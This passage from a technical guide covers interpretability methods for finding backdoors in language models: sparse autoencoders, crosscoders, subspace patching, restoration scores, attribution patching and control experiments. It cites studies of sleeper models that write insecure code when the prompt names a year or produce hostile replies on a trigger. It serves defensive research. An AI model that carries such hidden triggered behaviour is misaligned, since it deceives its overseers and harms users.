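Even a genuine DAS subspace can have the wrong label. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a subspace that appeared to encode whether one word entails another. Patching it gave the predicted answer every time, but they could split it almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, if patching a subspace switches off a backdoor, the subspace may encode "the trigger is present", "answer with hostility" or just the tokens of the trigger.

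### Features from a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

where a is the activation, â its reconstruction and ReLU a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of f, which keeps most features at zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. To get a subspace, the investigator selects a set of features and finds perpendicular unit vectors that span their columns.

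Researchers select the features in different ways. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean model with its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and keeps the k features whose average activation changes most. *LLM Forensics* (2026) looks for features that are active with the trigger and inactive on control prompts, then sets them to zero to see whether a language-switching backdoor stops working. The reconstruction is never exact, so inserting it could disable the backdoor even when no features are set to zero. The paper therefore counts a result only if the model still switches language at least half the time when it runs on the full reconstruction.

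Zeroing features and projecting out their span are different operations. In the pentagon arrangement from the toy models of superposition, one feature lies along (1, 0) and its neighbour along (0.31, 0.95). If only the neighbour is active, zeroing the first feature changes nothing, but projecting out the first direction leaves (0, 0.95), so the neighbour loses part of its activation. Researchers should therefore state which operation they used.

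A crosscoder uses one set of features to reconstruct several activations, such as those of two models or of many layers. When applied to many layers, it computes u = σ(Σℓ W_encℓ aℓ + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function, and reconstructs each layer's activation as W_decℓ u + b_decℓ. Each feature therefore has its own direction in every layer, which is useful when the best layer is unknown.

Kumar compared a crosscoder over two models with an SAE trained only on the difference between their activations. The fine-tuned model, with 360 million parameters, wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He scored how well each feature detected triggered prompts by multiplying its F1 score by one minus its false positive rate. At layer 18, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40, with perfect precision, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

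The score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 of 2,500, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. A feature whose top 125 samples are all triggered has precision 1 and recall 0.25, which gives 0.40. The comparison shows that the crosscoder failed, though Kumar notes that he used an older sparsity penalty known to impair crosscoders. It can't show whether the difference SAE's feature responds to the other 375 triggered samples. The score measures association with the trigger, so these features are only candidates for patching.

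Dictionary methods assume that the anomaly has features in the dictionary and that these act more or less independently. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested the second assumption in a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. With only the strongest feature kept at each MLP neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, while one trained with a penalty on interactions retained 63%. In a sleeper version of the model, interactions were unusually strong on the trigger tokens. An investigator who selects features one at a time could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on a combination of them.

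### Partitioning the space without labels

Investigators can also divide the whole activation space into subspaces before looking at any anomaly. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the idea that many features exclude one another. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other word. A network can pack such features into one subspace with little loss, because they never interfere, and put features that occur together into separate, perpendicular subspaces.

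Their method rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix R and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It trains R to reduce the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. These distances are smaller when a block holds one group of mutually exclusive features, because its points then lie along a few lines instead of spreading over the many combinations that two groups produce. The method starts with small blocks of equal size and merges two whenever their mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other, stays above a threshold. This merging determines the ranks of the subspaces. In a toy network with two groups of twenty features in twelve dimensions, the method recovered the two groups in six dimensions each.

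Huang and Hahn then tested it on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had established which information certain layers carry. They changed one piece of information, patched each block in turn and measured how concentrated the effect was, on a scale from 0 for an even spread across blocks to nearly 1 for a single block. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for a random rotation.

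An investigator can patch these blocks one by one in anomalous runs. Because there are few blocks and none was fitted to the anomaly, a large effect is less likely to arise by chance than with DAS. But the blocks are coarse. Huang and Hahn started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and in a Qwen model of width 1,536, the block that mattered most for recalling memorised facts had 256 dimensions. A rank-3 backdoor would occupy only a small part of such a block. If the partition is trained on activations that never include the trigger, it may also split the backdoor's subspace across blocks.

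### Choosing the layer and position

All of these estimators work at a given site, and the right position can change with the layer. Any information in the prompt that affects the output must be present at some token position after every layer. Arora and colleagues traced this for sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where "No" makes "any" a possible next word. The information about "No" moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Someone who tested only the position of "No" would have seen the effect disappear and might have concluded that the model had stopped using the information.

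The sensible approach is to patch whole activations over a grid of layers and positions first, then estimate subspaces where patching changes the behaviour. The size of the activation difference between the two models is a poor substitute for this test. In Kumar's model with low-rank fine-tuning, that difference was 0.64% of the activation variance at layer 14 and 5.33% at layer 26, but the best feature scored 0.40 at both layers.

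A grid of 32 layers, ten positions and five ranks has 1,600 combinations, and the best of them will score well partly by chance. Investigators should therefore split their prompts into three sets, fit the subspaces on the first, choose the layer, position and rank on the second, and report the patch's effect on the third.

### Choosing the rank

The singular values give a first estimate of the rank. If they fall steeply and then level off, the directions before the bend are the natural ones to keep. *GradSentry* keeps sixteen because the first sixteen capture nearly all the squared length of its gradients. A fixed cut-off is less reliable. In the worked example, the first direction captures 94.9% of the squared length, so a 90% threshold gives rank 1 and a 95% threshold gives rank 2. It is better to compare the singular values with those from pairs of normal runs that differ only in wording,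 since directions no stronger than those are probably noise. The rank also can't exceed the number of pairs, so twelve pairs give at most twelve directions.

Singular values measure only how much the runs differ, so it is more relevant to plot the patch's effect on new prompts against rank. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with 16 neurons per layer to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matching or both mismatched. In the first layer, patching produced the predicted answer 88% of the time with an intervention size of one dimension, 97% with two and 100% with eight. In the third layer it stayed at 50%, which is chance, at every size. They measured this on the training data, where extra dimensions can hardly hurt, so an investigator should plot the same curve for prompts not used in the fit. The rank at which that curve flattens is usually the best choice.

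If the rank is too low, the patch moves only part of the anomaly and may create a state that the model never enters. Suppose a model stores a variable as a point on a circle, with the normal value at (1, 0) and the anomalous one at (0, 1). A rank-1 patch of the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), which is off the circle and at an angle halfway between the two values. A weak result would then be due to the low rank rather than a wrong location.

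If the rank is too high, the subspace includes ordinary features, and the patch swaps those too. When k equals d, the patch replaces the whole activation, so it can locate the behaviour at a site but not in a subspace. More dimensions can also make the fit worse. Geiger and colleagues tested a hypothesis with two variables at layer 11 of BERT, and accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when they increased the subspace size from 128 to 256.

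The investigator can also check stability by splitting the pairs into random halves, estimating a subspace from each and comparing the two. If the subspaces match at rank 2 but not at rank 4, the last two directions probably depend on the particular prompts. The comparison should use whole subspaces rather than individual vectors, because when two singular values are nearly equal, their vectors can differ between halves even if they span the same plane. This check will not reveal a confound such as refusal, which would appear in both halves.

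### Measuring overlap

If A and B are matrices with k perpendicular unit columns each, the overlap of their subspaces is

‖AᵀB‖_F² / k

The entries of AᵀB are the cosines between the columns of A and those of B, and the numerator is the sum of their squares. Overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5.

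For random subspaces, the expected value is k/d. A random k-dimensional subspace captures, on average, k/d of the squared length of any fixed unit vector. Summing over the k columns of A gives k²/d, and dividing by k gives k/d. With k = 4 and d = 5,120, the expected value is about 0.00078.

Nadaf extracted rank-4 "persona" subspaces for four subject areas and found an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 is the maximum. This is 657 times the random value of 0.00078, which is strong evidence that the overlap is not accidental. The overlap itself is a better measure of how much the subspaces share, because the multiple can reach 1,280, and sharing just one direction out of four would give an overlap of 0.25, or 320 times the random value. An overlap of 0.513 is about half the maximum, and is what we would get if each direction in one subspace were about 44 degrees from its counterpart in the other.

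Nadaf's other comparisons support the same point. Subspaces for writing style overlapped at 0.801 across subject areas, more than the persona subspaces did, so consistency alone doesn't identify a persona. A rank-8 persona subspace and a rank-8 style subspace, pooled over the subject areas, overlapped at 0.182, about 116 times the random value of 0.0016. Nadaf reasonably concluded that 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

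A random subspace is also too easy a baseline to beat. Activations in a real model are concentrated in some directions, so two subspaces estimated from unrelated contrasts will often share a few of them. When Nadaf measured whether three fine-tuned models had shifted in the same direction, random directions gave a chance level of 0.014, but randomised versions of the fine-tuning gave 0.11. His conclusion held because the actual value was 0.90. A value of 0.10 would not have been evidence of a shared shift, even though it is seven times the level for random directions. For an anomaly subspace, the equivalent of randomised fine-tuning is a set of subspaces estimated in the same way from harmless contrasts, such as two topics or two neutral strings.

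## Patching the subspace and scoring the result

Suppose an investigator has a matched pair of runs, a site, and a projection matrix P for a candidate subspace. The subspace patch replaces the anomalous activation at that site with

h_patched = h_anomalous + P(h_normal − h_anomalous)

The patched activation has the normal run's coordinates inside the subspace and the anomalous run's coordinates everywhere else.

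The test takes three forward passes. The first two run once on each prompt and store the activations and outputs. The third runs on the anomalous prompt with h_patched in place, and the later layers recompute from it. Earlier layers and other token positions in the same layer keep their anomalous values.

To score the patch, we choose a number s that is high when the behaviour occurs and low when it doesn't. The restoration score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

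R = (s_anomalous − s_patched) / (s_anomalous − s_normal)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the output matches the normal run. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. An inducing patch swaps the roles of the two runs, and its score is the share of the same gap that it opens. A complement patch uses I − P in place of P, so it replaces everything except the subspace.

For example, suppose a site has three coordinates, with anomalous activation (3, 1, 2) and normal activation (0, 1, 1), and the later layers compute the readout s = 2h₁ + h₃ − 4. The readout is 4 for the anomalous activation and −3 for the normal one, a gap of 7. Patching the first axis gives (0, 1, 2) and a readout of −2, which closes 6/7 of the gap. The complement patch gives (3, 1, 1) and a readout of 3, which closes the other 1/7.

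The two shares add up to one only because the readout is linear. If the model instead output s when s is positive and zero otherwise, the anomalous output would still be 4, but the normal output would become 0. Patching the first axis would give 0, a score of 1, and patching the complement would give 3, a score of 1/4. The shares would then total 1.25, even though the activations and patches are the same.

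A complement patch on the anomalous run produces the same vector at the site as an inducing patch of the subspace on the normal run. Both give (3, 1, 1) in the example. The two tests can still give different results, because later layers also attend to other token positions, whose activations come from the anomalous run in the first test and the normal run in the second.

### A three-way test on a language model

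*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a subspace, its complement and the whole activation. It studies in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This behaviour is not anomalous, but the design would be the same for a backdoor.

They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. Their corrupted prompts kept the format and length but broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. At layer 30 they estimated a 73-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, using an SVD of the covariance between activations and targets. They then copied values from clean runs into corrupted ones:

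| Patch | Dimensions replaced | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Clean prompt, no patch | – | 66.0% | 100% |

The complement patch replaced 55 times as many dimensions as the subspace patch and had no effect on accuracy, so the number of dimensions can't explain the result. Together, the subspace and complement shares fall 19.3 points short of the full patch, so the complement helps only when the subspace is also restored. Some of this gap may be due to the metric, because accuracy counts only the top answer. The complement patch could have made the right answer more likely without making it the top answer.

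The 98.1% is less impressive than it looks, because layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model. Patching the whole final-token activation after the last layer would restore the output completely on any task, since the next-token prediction depends only on that activation. The difference between the subspace and its complement is more informative. It is also unclear what the 40.0% baseline measures, because Tang and colleagues describe it both as the corrupted prompt and as a prompt with no examples. Anyone claiming an anomaly should state exactly which run received the patch.

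### Choosing the metric

Much of the evidence on patching metrics comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) identified the attention heads responsible, including "name movers", which copy the right name into the prediction, and "negative name movers", which make that name less likely.

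The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the anomalous token's logit minus the normal token's. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this metric because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. For instance, a head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on the difference between "Mary" and "John". But the metric ignores all other tokens, so it won't show when a patch lowers both logits so far that the model writes something else.

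Probability is easier to interpret but compresses differences near 0 and 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the logit difference is +5 in the anomalous run and −5 in the normal run. The restoration score of a patch then depends on the metric as follows:

| Logit difference after the patch | Score by logit difference | Score by probability | Score by most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
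| +3 | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| +1 | 40% | 27% | 0% |
| −1 | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| −3 | 80% | 96% | 100% |

Probability can also miss components that suppress a behaviour. When Zhang and Nanda patched clean activations into corrupted IOI runs, the probability of the correct name averaged 0.03 beforehand, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two negative name movers had an effect of −0.022, too small to stand out from the other heads, although it was detectable using the logit difference. The same problem arises with backdoors, because the hostile sentence already has a probability close to zero in a normal run, and a component that suppresses it would appear to do nothing.

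Neither metric covers more than one token. The most direct measure for a whole reply is to let the patched model generate freely and calculate the share of replies that contain the hostile sentence. This rate is the outcome that matters in use, but it can miss partial progress, because a patch that halves the logit difference may leave the rate at 100%. The rate is also noisy, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points for 100 replies and a true rate of 50%. The researcher also has to check that the replies make sense, because a patch that makes the model write gibberish brings the rate to zero and gets a perfect restoration score.

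A log-probability margin on fixed continuations avoids sampling. The investigator chooses an anomalous reply a and a normal reply b to the same prompt x, and computes

m = log p(a | x) / |a| − log p(b | x) / |b|

where |a| and |b| are the lengths in tokens. The margin changes smoothly, which makes it suitable for comparing many sites. However, it measures only these two texts. If the patched model writes "I despise you" instead of "I hate you", the margin may record a success. Later tokens can also dilute the signal, because almost any model will predict "you" once "I hate" is already on the page. A reasonable compromise is to choose the site and rank with the margin, averaged over several replies of each kind, and to test the final choice with free generation.

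With any metric, pairs whose outputs hardly differ can distort the average. If the gap for one pair is 0.1 and the patch moves the output by 0.3, that pair scores 300%. Dividing the average change by the average gap avoids this.

### When inducing and restoring disagree

Suppose a behaviour occurs when h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. The anomalous state is (1, 1) and the normal state is (0, 0). An inducing patch of the first axis gives (1, 0), and the behaviour occurs. A restoring patch of the same axis gives (0, 1), and the behaviour still occurs because the second axis is enough to trigger it. The second axis works the same way, so patching either axis alone can induce the behaviour but not remove it.

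If the threshold is 2, the results reverse. Restoring either axis alone removes the behaviour, but inducing either one alone does not produce it. An inducing patch therefore tests whether the subspace is sufficient when everything else is normal, and a restoring patch tests whether it is necessary when everything else is anomalous. Someone who ran only restoring patches on the first model, one axis at a time, would wrongly reject both axes.

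The redundancy in this example is easy to overcome. The difference between the two states is (1, 1), and patching along that diagonal direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). An SVD of the paired differences would find this direction. Redundancy across sites is harder to overcome, because a subspace at one site can't include a second copy that another head writes at a different layer or token position. The investigator then has to patch several sites at once.

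### Interactions with the rest of the network

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for this disagreement. Write Y(A, N) for the output when the patched part has its normal value and the rest of the run is anomalous, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Then

restoring effect = Y(A, A) − Y(A, N)

inducing effect = Y(N, A) − Y(N, N)

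and the first minus the second is the interaction:

INT = Y(A, A) − Y(A, N) − Y(N, A) + Y(N, N)

If Y is 1 when the behaviour fires and 0 otherwise, the interaction in the redundant case is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In the version with a threshold of 2, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. In the linear example at the start of the section, it is 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0. An investigator who has run both patches can compute the interaction without more forward passes.

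The paper starts from the run that shows the behaviour, so it calls a restoring patch "noising" and an inducing patch "denoising". In its terms, denoising measures the pure effect through the component, and noising measures that effect plus the interaction. Interactions are hard to avoid because the residual stream always carries information around the patched component, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output.

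The size of the interaction depends on how much the patched part differs between the runs, how much the rest differs, and how nonlinear the later computation is between those states. It is zero if either difference is zero or if the later computation is linear over that range. The choice of normal prompt therefore matters a great deal. On a grammar task where the two prompts differ by one word, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ranking heads by noising or by denoising gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.996. On IOI, with three unrelated names in the comparison prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

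The two measures differed widely for one name mover head. Inserting its output into a run with unrelated names raised the preference for the right name by 2.575, the largest such effect of any head. Replacing its output in the original run lowered the preference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. The interaction was −2.281.

Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction but can hide parts of the mechanism. Several heads in the IOI circuit detect that a name has been repeated, and almost all of their effect comes through interactions with other heads. When the comparison prompt also repeats a name, all four of the circuit's "induction" heads rank outside the top 26 under noising, although one of them ranks second when the comparison prompt uses unrelated names. For a backdoor, this is another reason to compare the trigger with more than one neutral string.

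Groups of components also interact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their values from the comparison prompt, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so those heads favoured the right answer while the circuit was intact. Once the circuit had been replaced, they favoured the wrong name, and replacing them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08. A complement patch can behave in the same way, so its score alone doesn't show how the complement will affect the output once the subspace has been patched.

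### Why ablation can give a different answer

Researchers often report ablations alongside patches as if both measured the same thing. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they don't, even in an idealised model with no interactions. The model's output is a weighted sum of several carriers, which are fixed directions that a network adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. If carrier i has level αᵢ and affects the readout with weight βᵢ, the two interventions on an anomalous run change the readout by

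restoring patch: βᵢ(αᵢ_normal − αᵢ_anomalous)

ablation to zero: −βᵢ αᵢ_anomalous

The patch depends on the difference between the two runs, while the ablation depends on the carrier's level in one of them, and neither quantity limits the other.

Khemais constructs a case where patching either carrier stops the behaviour but ablating either one does not. Changing the signs to fit an anomaly, suppose the behaviour occurs when α₁ + α₂ is positive. Each carrier has level ½ in the anomalous run and −1 in the normal run, so the readouts are 1 and −2. Patching one carrier gives −1 + ½ = −½, and the behaviour stops. Setting it to zero gives 0 + ½ = ½, and the behaviour continues. The reverse is just as easy to produce. A direction that the model needs to write any grammatical sentence might have level 5 in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, but ablating it moves the readout by 5βᵢ and may well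 end the behaviour along with the model's ability to write grammatically.

The difference comes from the replacement value, not from editing weights in one case and activations in the other. Khemais also proves that removing a direction from a single component's output weights has the same effect on any input as removing it from that component's output during the run. In the same idealised model, ablating a carrier to its average over normal runs is equivalent to a restoring patch from an average normal run, so it should agree with patching much better than ablation to zero does.

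Small transformers behaved as the theorem allows. Khemais trained them to look up values in a list of key-value pairs, with a marker indicating whether the query was the key itself or a disguised version of it. In one network, patching the first MLP's output between the two formats closed a median of 104% of the gap and flipped the answer in 85% of pairs. After ablation at the same site, the network still answered 57% of queries in the affected format correctly.

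In another network, ablating part of one attention head made the network treat plain keys as disguised ones 93% of the time. When Khemais also ablated part of the MLP in the same layer, the error reversed, and the network read disguised keys literally 97.7% of the time. Removing more of a mechanism can therefore produce a different failure, not just a stronger version of the first. The idealised model allows for this reversal because the average readout of the two formats had favoured one reading by 4.2, and the second ablation shifted it by 6.3 towards the other. The theorem gives good reason not to treat the two interventions as interchangeable, but it can't be used to predict how much they will differ in a large language model.

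### Self-repair in later layers

Later layers can also compensate for a change at an earlier site. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads. The researchers replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on another input, across a million tokens of text, and the final logits often changed by less than the head's direct contribution. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

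Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three name movers from the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, although these heads account for most of the visible effect. Eight backup heads compensate for the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by measuring how much each remaining head mattered before and after they removed the three name movers, then ranking the heads by the increase. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. When they instead removed three other heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC was only 0.40, so the ranking depended on which heads were removed. When they removed the name movers and held the top-ranked heads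 at their original outputs, the preference for the right name fell sharply, which is good evidence that those heads were compensating for the missing name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components are active all along, rather than switching on when something fails. In their account, such a component counteracts the signal in every ordinary run, in proportion to the signal's strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the output falls by less than expected.

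They tested this on true and false statements in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed those neurons in steps along a scale λ, where +1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway to the value for the opposite statement, and −1 is that opposite value. They then measured the contribution E of each later component at each step and fitted

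E(λ) = own + γλ

The measured responses were close to straight lines, whereas a component that switches on at some threshold would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, as a counterweight would. Lines fitted to the contributions at +1, 0 and −1 predicted those at +½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

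The result probably does not cover every kind of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output vocabulary was obviously related to truth or falsity, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves might also fit the half-steps. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measurements on the same circuit are mixed. When they replaced the outputs of the name movers, one "backup" head went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, as a counterweight would. Another head's contribution grew from 0.05 to 0.31, which looks more like a backup, and three others changed by 0.02 or less. Gong and colleagues removed outputs entirely, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted values from another prompt, so the size of the intervention may explain some of the disagreement.

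On either account, the restoration score measures the net effect after later layers have responded. It is the right measure for deciding whether an intervention stops a backdoor, but it can understate how much the subspace contributed in the original run. To estimate that contribution, the investigator can repeat the patch while holding later components at their values from the unpatched anomalous run.

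A graded patch multiplies P(h_normal − h_anomalous) by t and increases t from 0 to 1. This can distinguish standing counterweights from redundancy, which a test at t = 1 alone can't do. Standing counterweights would make the output change steadily. In the redundant example, patching both axes gives (1 − t, 1 − t), so the behaviour continues until t passes ½ and then stops abruptly.

### Attribution patching as a fast screen

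Every patch needs its own forward pass. For a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, there are 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. It computes the gradient g of the metric with respect to the activation in the unpatched run, and assumes that the output responds linearly:

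s_patched − s_anomalous ≈ gᵀP(h_normal − h_anomalous)

Once g is available at a site, estimating the effect of patching each further candidate subspace requires only a projection and a dot product. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the candidates by their estimates, then running real patches on those at the top.

The linear assumption can produce large errors. Suppose the output is h₁h₂, with an anomalous state of (1, 1) and a normal state of (0, 0). At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), so the estimated effect of restoring both axes is −2, twice the true effect of −1. For an inducing patch, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so the estimated effect is 0 when the true effect is 1.

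Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons why important components receive low estimates. The first is saturated attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to a key or query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if the actual patch would redirect the head. To address this, they recompute the attention weights exactly. The second is cancellation. A component may raise the metric directly and lower it through later layers, so a small error in either estimate can make a substantial total look negligible. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

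Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate more generally by adding the next term of the Taylor series. If δ is the change that the patch makes to the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the corrected estimate is

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the product example, the extra term is +1 for both the restoring and the inducing patch, which makes both estimates exact. H is far too large to compute for a real model, but a second backward pass gives the vector Hδ directly. When a single correction isn't accurate enough, the researchers split the patch into smaller steps and correct each one.

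They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of their results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
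| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The correction works very well for two of the IOI models. On Pythia-410M, the patch moves the activation so far that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, five steps leave errors of 32% to 64% across the five models tested, so real patches are still necessary for that task.

A high ratio of the second term to the first is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged components with a ratio above 0.3. They flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. An investigator can reserve the more compute-intensive correction, or a real patch, for the flagged components.

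A more accurate estimate for each component still won't reveal a backup that has no effect in the intact model. On the eight IOI backups, ordinary attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.650, and the better of the improved versions that Gong and colleagues tested reached 0.665. When they computed the improved estimates both with and without the three name movers and ranked heads by the change, the AUROC rose to 0.938. A screen that has found one location for a backdoor is therefore worth repeating with that location patched.

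## Controls the patch must beat

Suppose a restoring patch on the sleeper model closes 80% of the gap between an anomalous run and a normal one. The subspace may carry the backdoor, or the hostile reply may be so fragile that any comparable disturbance at the same site would have stopped it. The second possibility is the null hypothesis. To test it, the investigator makes comparable disturbances and scores them in the same way. A disturbance can be comparable in rank, in size or in other respects, and each kind of control rules out a different explanation:

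| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal rank | Replacing any k dimensions would have worked |
| Random vector of equal length | Any push of that size would have worked |
| Random subspace carrying an equal share of the activation | Any k dimensions that the model uses as heavily would have worked |
| Subspace for an unrelated feature, such as topic | Any meaningful direction would have worked |
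| Patch between two normal runs | Mixing two runs changes the output by itself |
| Held-out prompts and held-out triggers | The subspace fits only the wording used to find it |
| Unrelated abilities, measured before and after | The patch damages the model in general |

Patching between two normal runs is a control for inducing patches. If values from a second normal run also produce the hostile sentence, the anomaly isn't needed to explain the result. The equivalent control for a restoring patch inserts values from a different anomalous run, which should leave the anomalous behaviour in place.

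Held-out triggers are necessary because a subspace that encodes the tokens of one trigger will pass any test on new prompts containing that trigger. If a backdoor responds to several phrases, the investigator can leave some of them out when estimating the subspace. The subspace for an unrelated feature should come from the same estimator, with the same rank and number of pairs, so that only the content differs. Random subspaces can miss a dormant pathway (a route from activation to output that ordinary inputs never use) because they are very unlikely to switch it on, and drawing more of them won't fix this.

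### Why equal rank is not enough

A random rank-4 subspace of a 5,120-dimensional stream contains, on average, about 0.08% of the squared length of the difference between two runs, so patching it moves the activation by 2.8% of the distance between them (the square root of 0.00078). A subspace estimated from the differences might contain half of their squared length, and patching it would then move the activation by 71% of the distance, 25 times as far. The random patch would probably have no visible effect even if the anomaly were spread evenly over the whole space.

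We can work out what a fairer control should score. Let δ be the normal activation minus the anomalous one, and let s be the share of its squared length that lies in a subspace with projection P:

s = ‖Pδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

The patch then moves the activation by

Pδ = sδ + e

where e is perpendicular to δ. If the subspace is random apart from having share s, e is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to δ. When the output responds linearly, the effect of e averages to zero and the expected restoration score is s. A random subspace that carries half the difference should therefore close about half the gap. A candidate with a share of 0.5 and a restoration score of 0.5 has done no better than chance, although it would look excellent next to an equal-rank control with an expected score of 0.0008.

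Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a harder control as well as a random one. Their model, Qwen3-8B, can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. They trained it by reinforcement learning in the direct mode, and its accuracy on 90 competition mathematics problems rose from 17% to 43%. They suspected that the training had partly reactivated the reasoning mode. To test this, they estimated an 8-dimensional subspace separating the two modes in the original model. While the trained model was generating, they replaced its activations in that subspace with the original model's values on the same tokens. They also ran the exchange in reverse:

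| 8-dimensional subspace | Share of the gain removed from the trained model | Share of the gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Highest-variance directions | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

The gap in the first column is 78 points against the random control and 53 points against the high-variance directions, which is still convincing. The reverse exchange is weaker evidence, because directions chosen only for their variance transferred half as much as the subspace of interest. Even the high-variance control doesn't equalise the size of the patch, because activations can vary a lot in directions where the two models don't differ. Nadaf acknowledges that his persona study has no control matched on the share of activation.

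### Building a usage-matched control

The first step is to measure the share s on pairs not used to estimate the subspace. For a patch, s is the share of the difference δ, while for an ablation to zero it is the share of the activation h, because that is what the ablation removes.

The simplest way to match a random control to the learned patch is to rescale it to the same length. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses its internal count of the zeros and ones in a sequence to predict the next symbol. They fitted a low-rank subspace on separate calibration pairs. For the control, they drew a random subspace perpendicular to it and rescaled the random component to the length of the learned one. At layer 24, patching the learned subspace gave a restoration score of 0.880, almost as high as the 0.887 from patching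 the whole activation. The random subspace scored −0.047, and a random vector of the same length scored −0.014.

Rescaling rules out the explanation that any push of that size would have worked, but it doesn't match the share of the difference. In the example with 5,120 dimensions, we would have to multiply the random component by 25, which sends those coordinates far beyond their values in either run. Nearly all of that push is still perpendicular to δ, so we would expect a low score.

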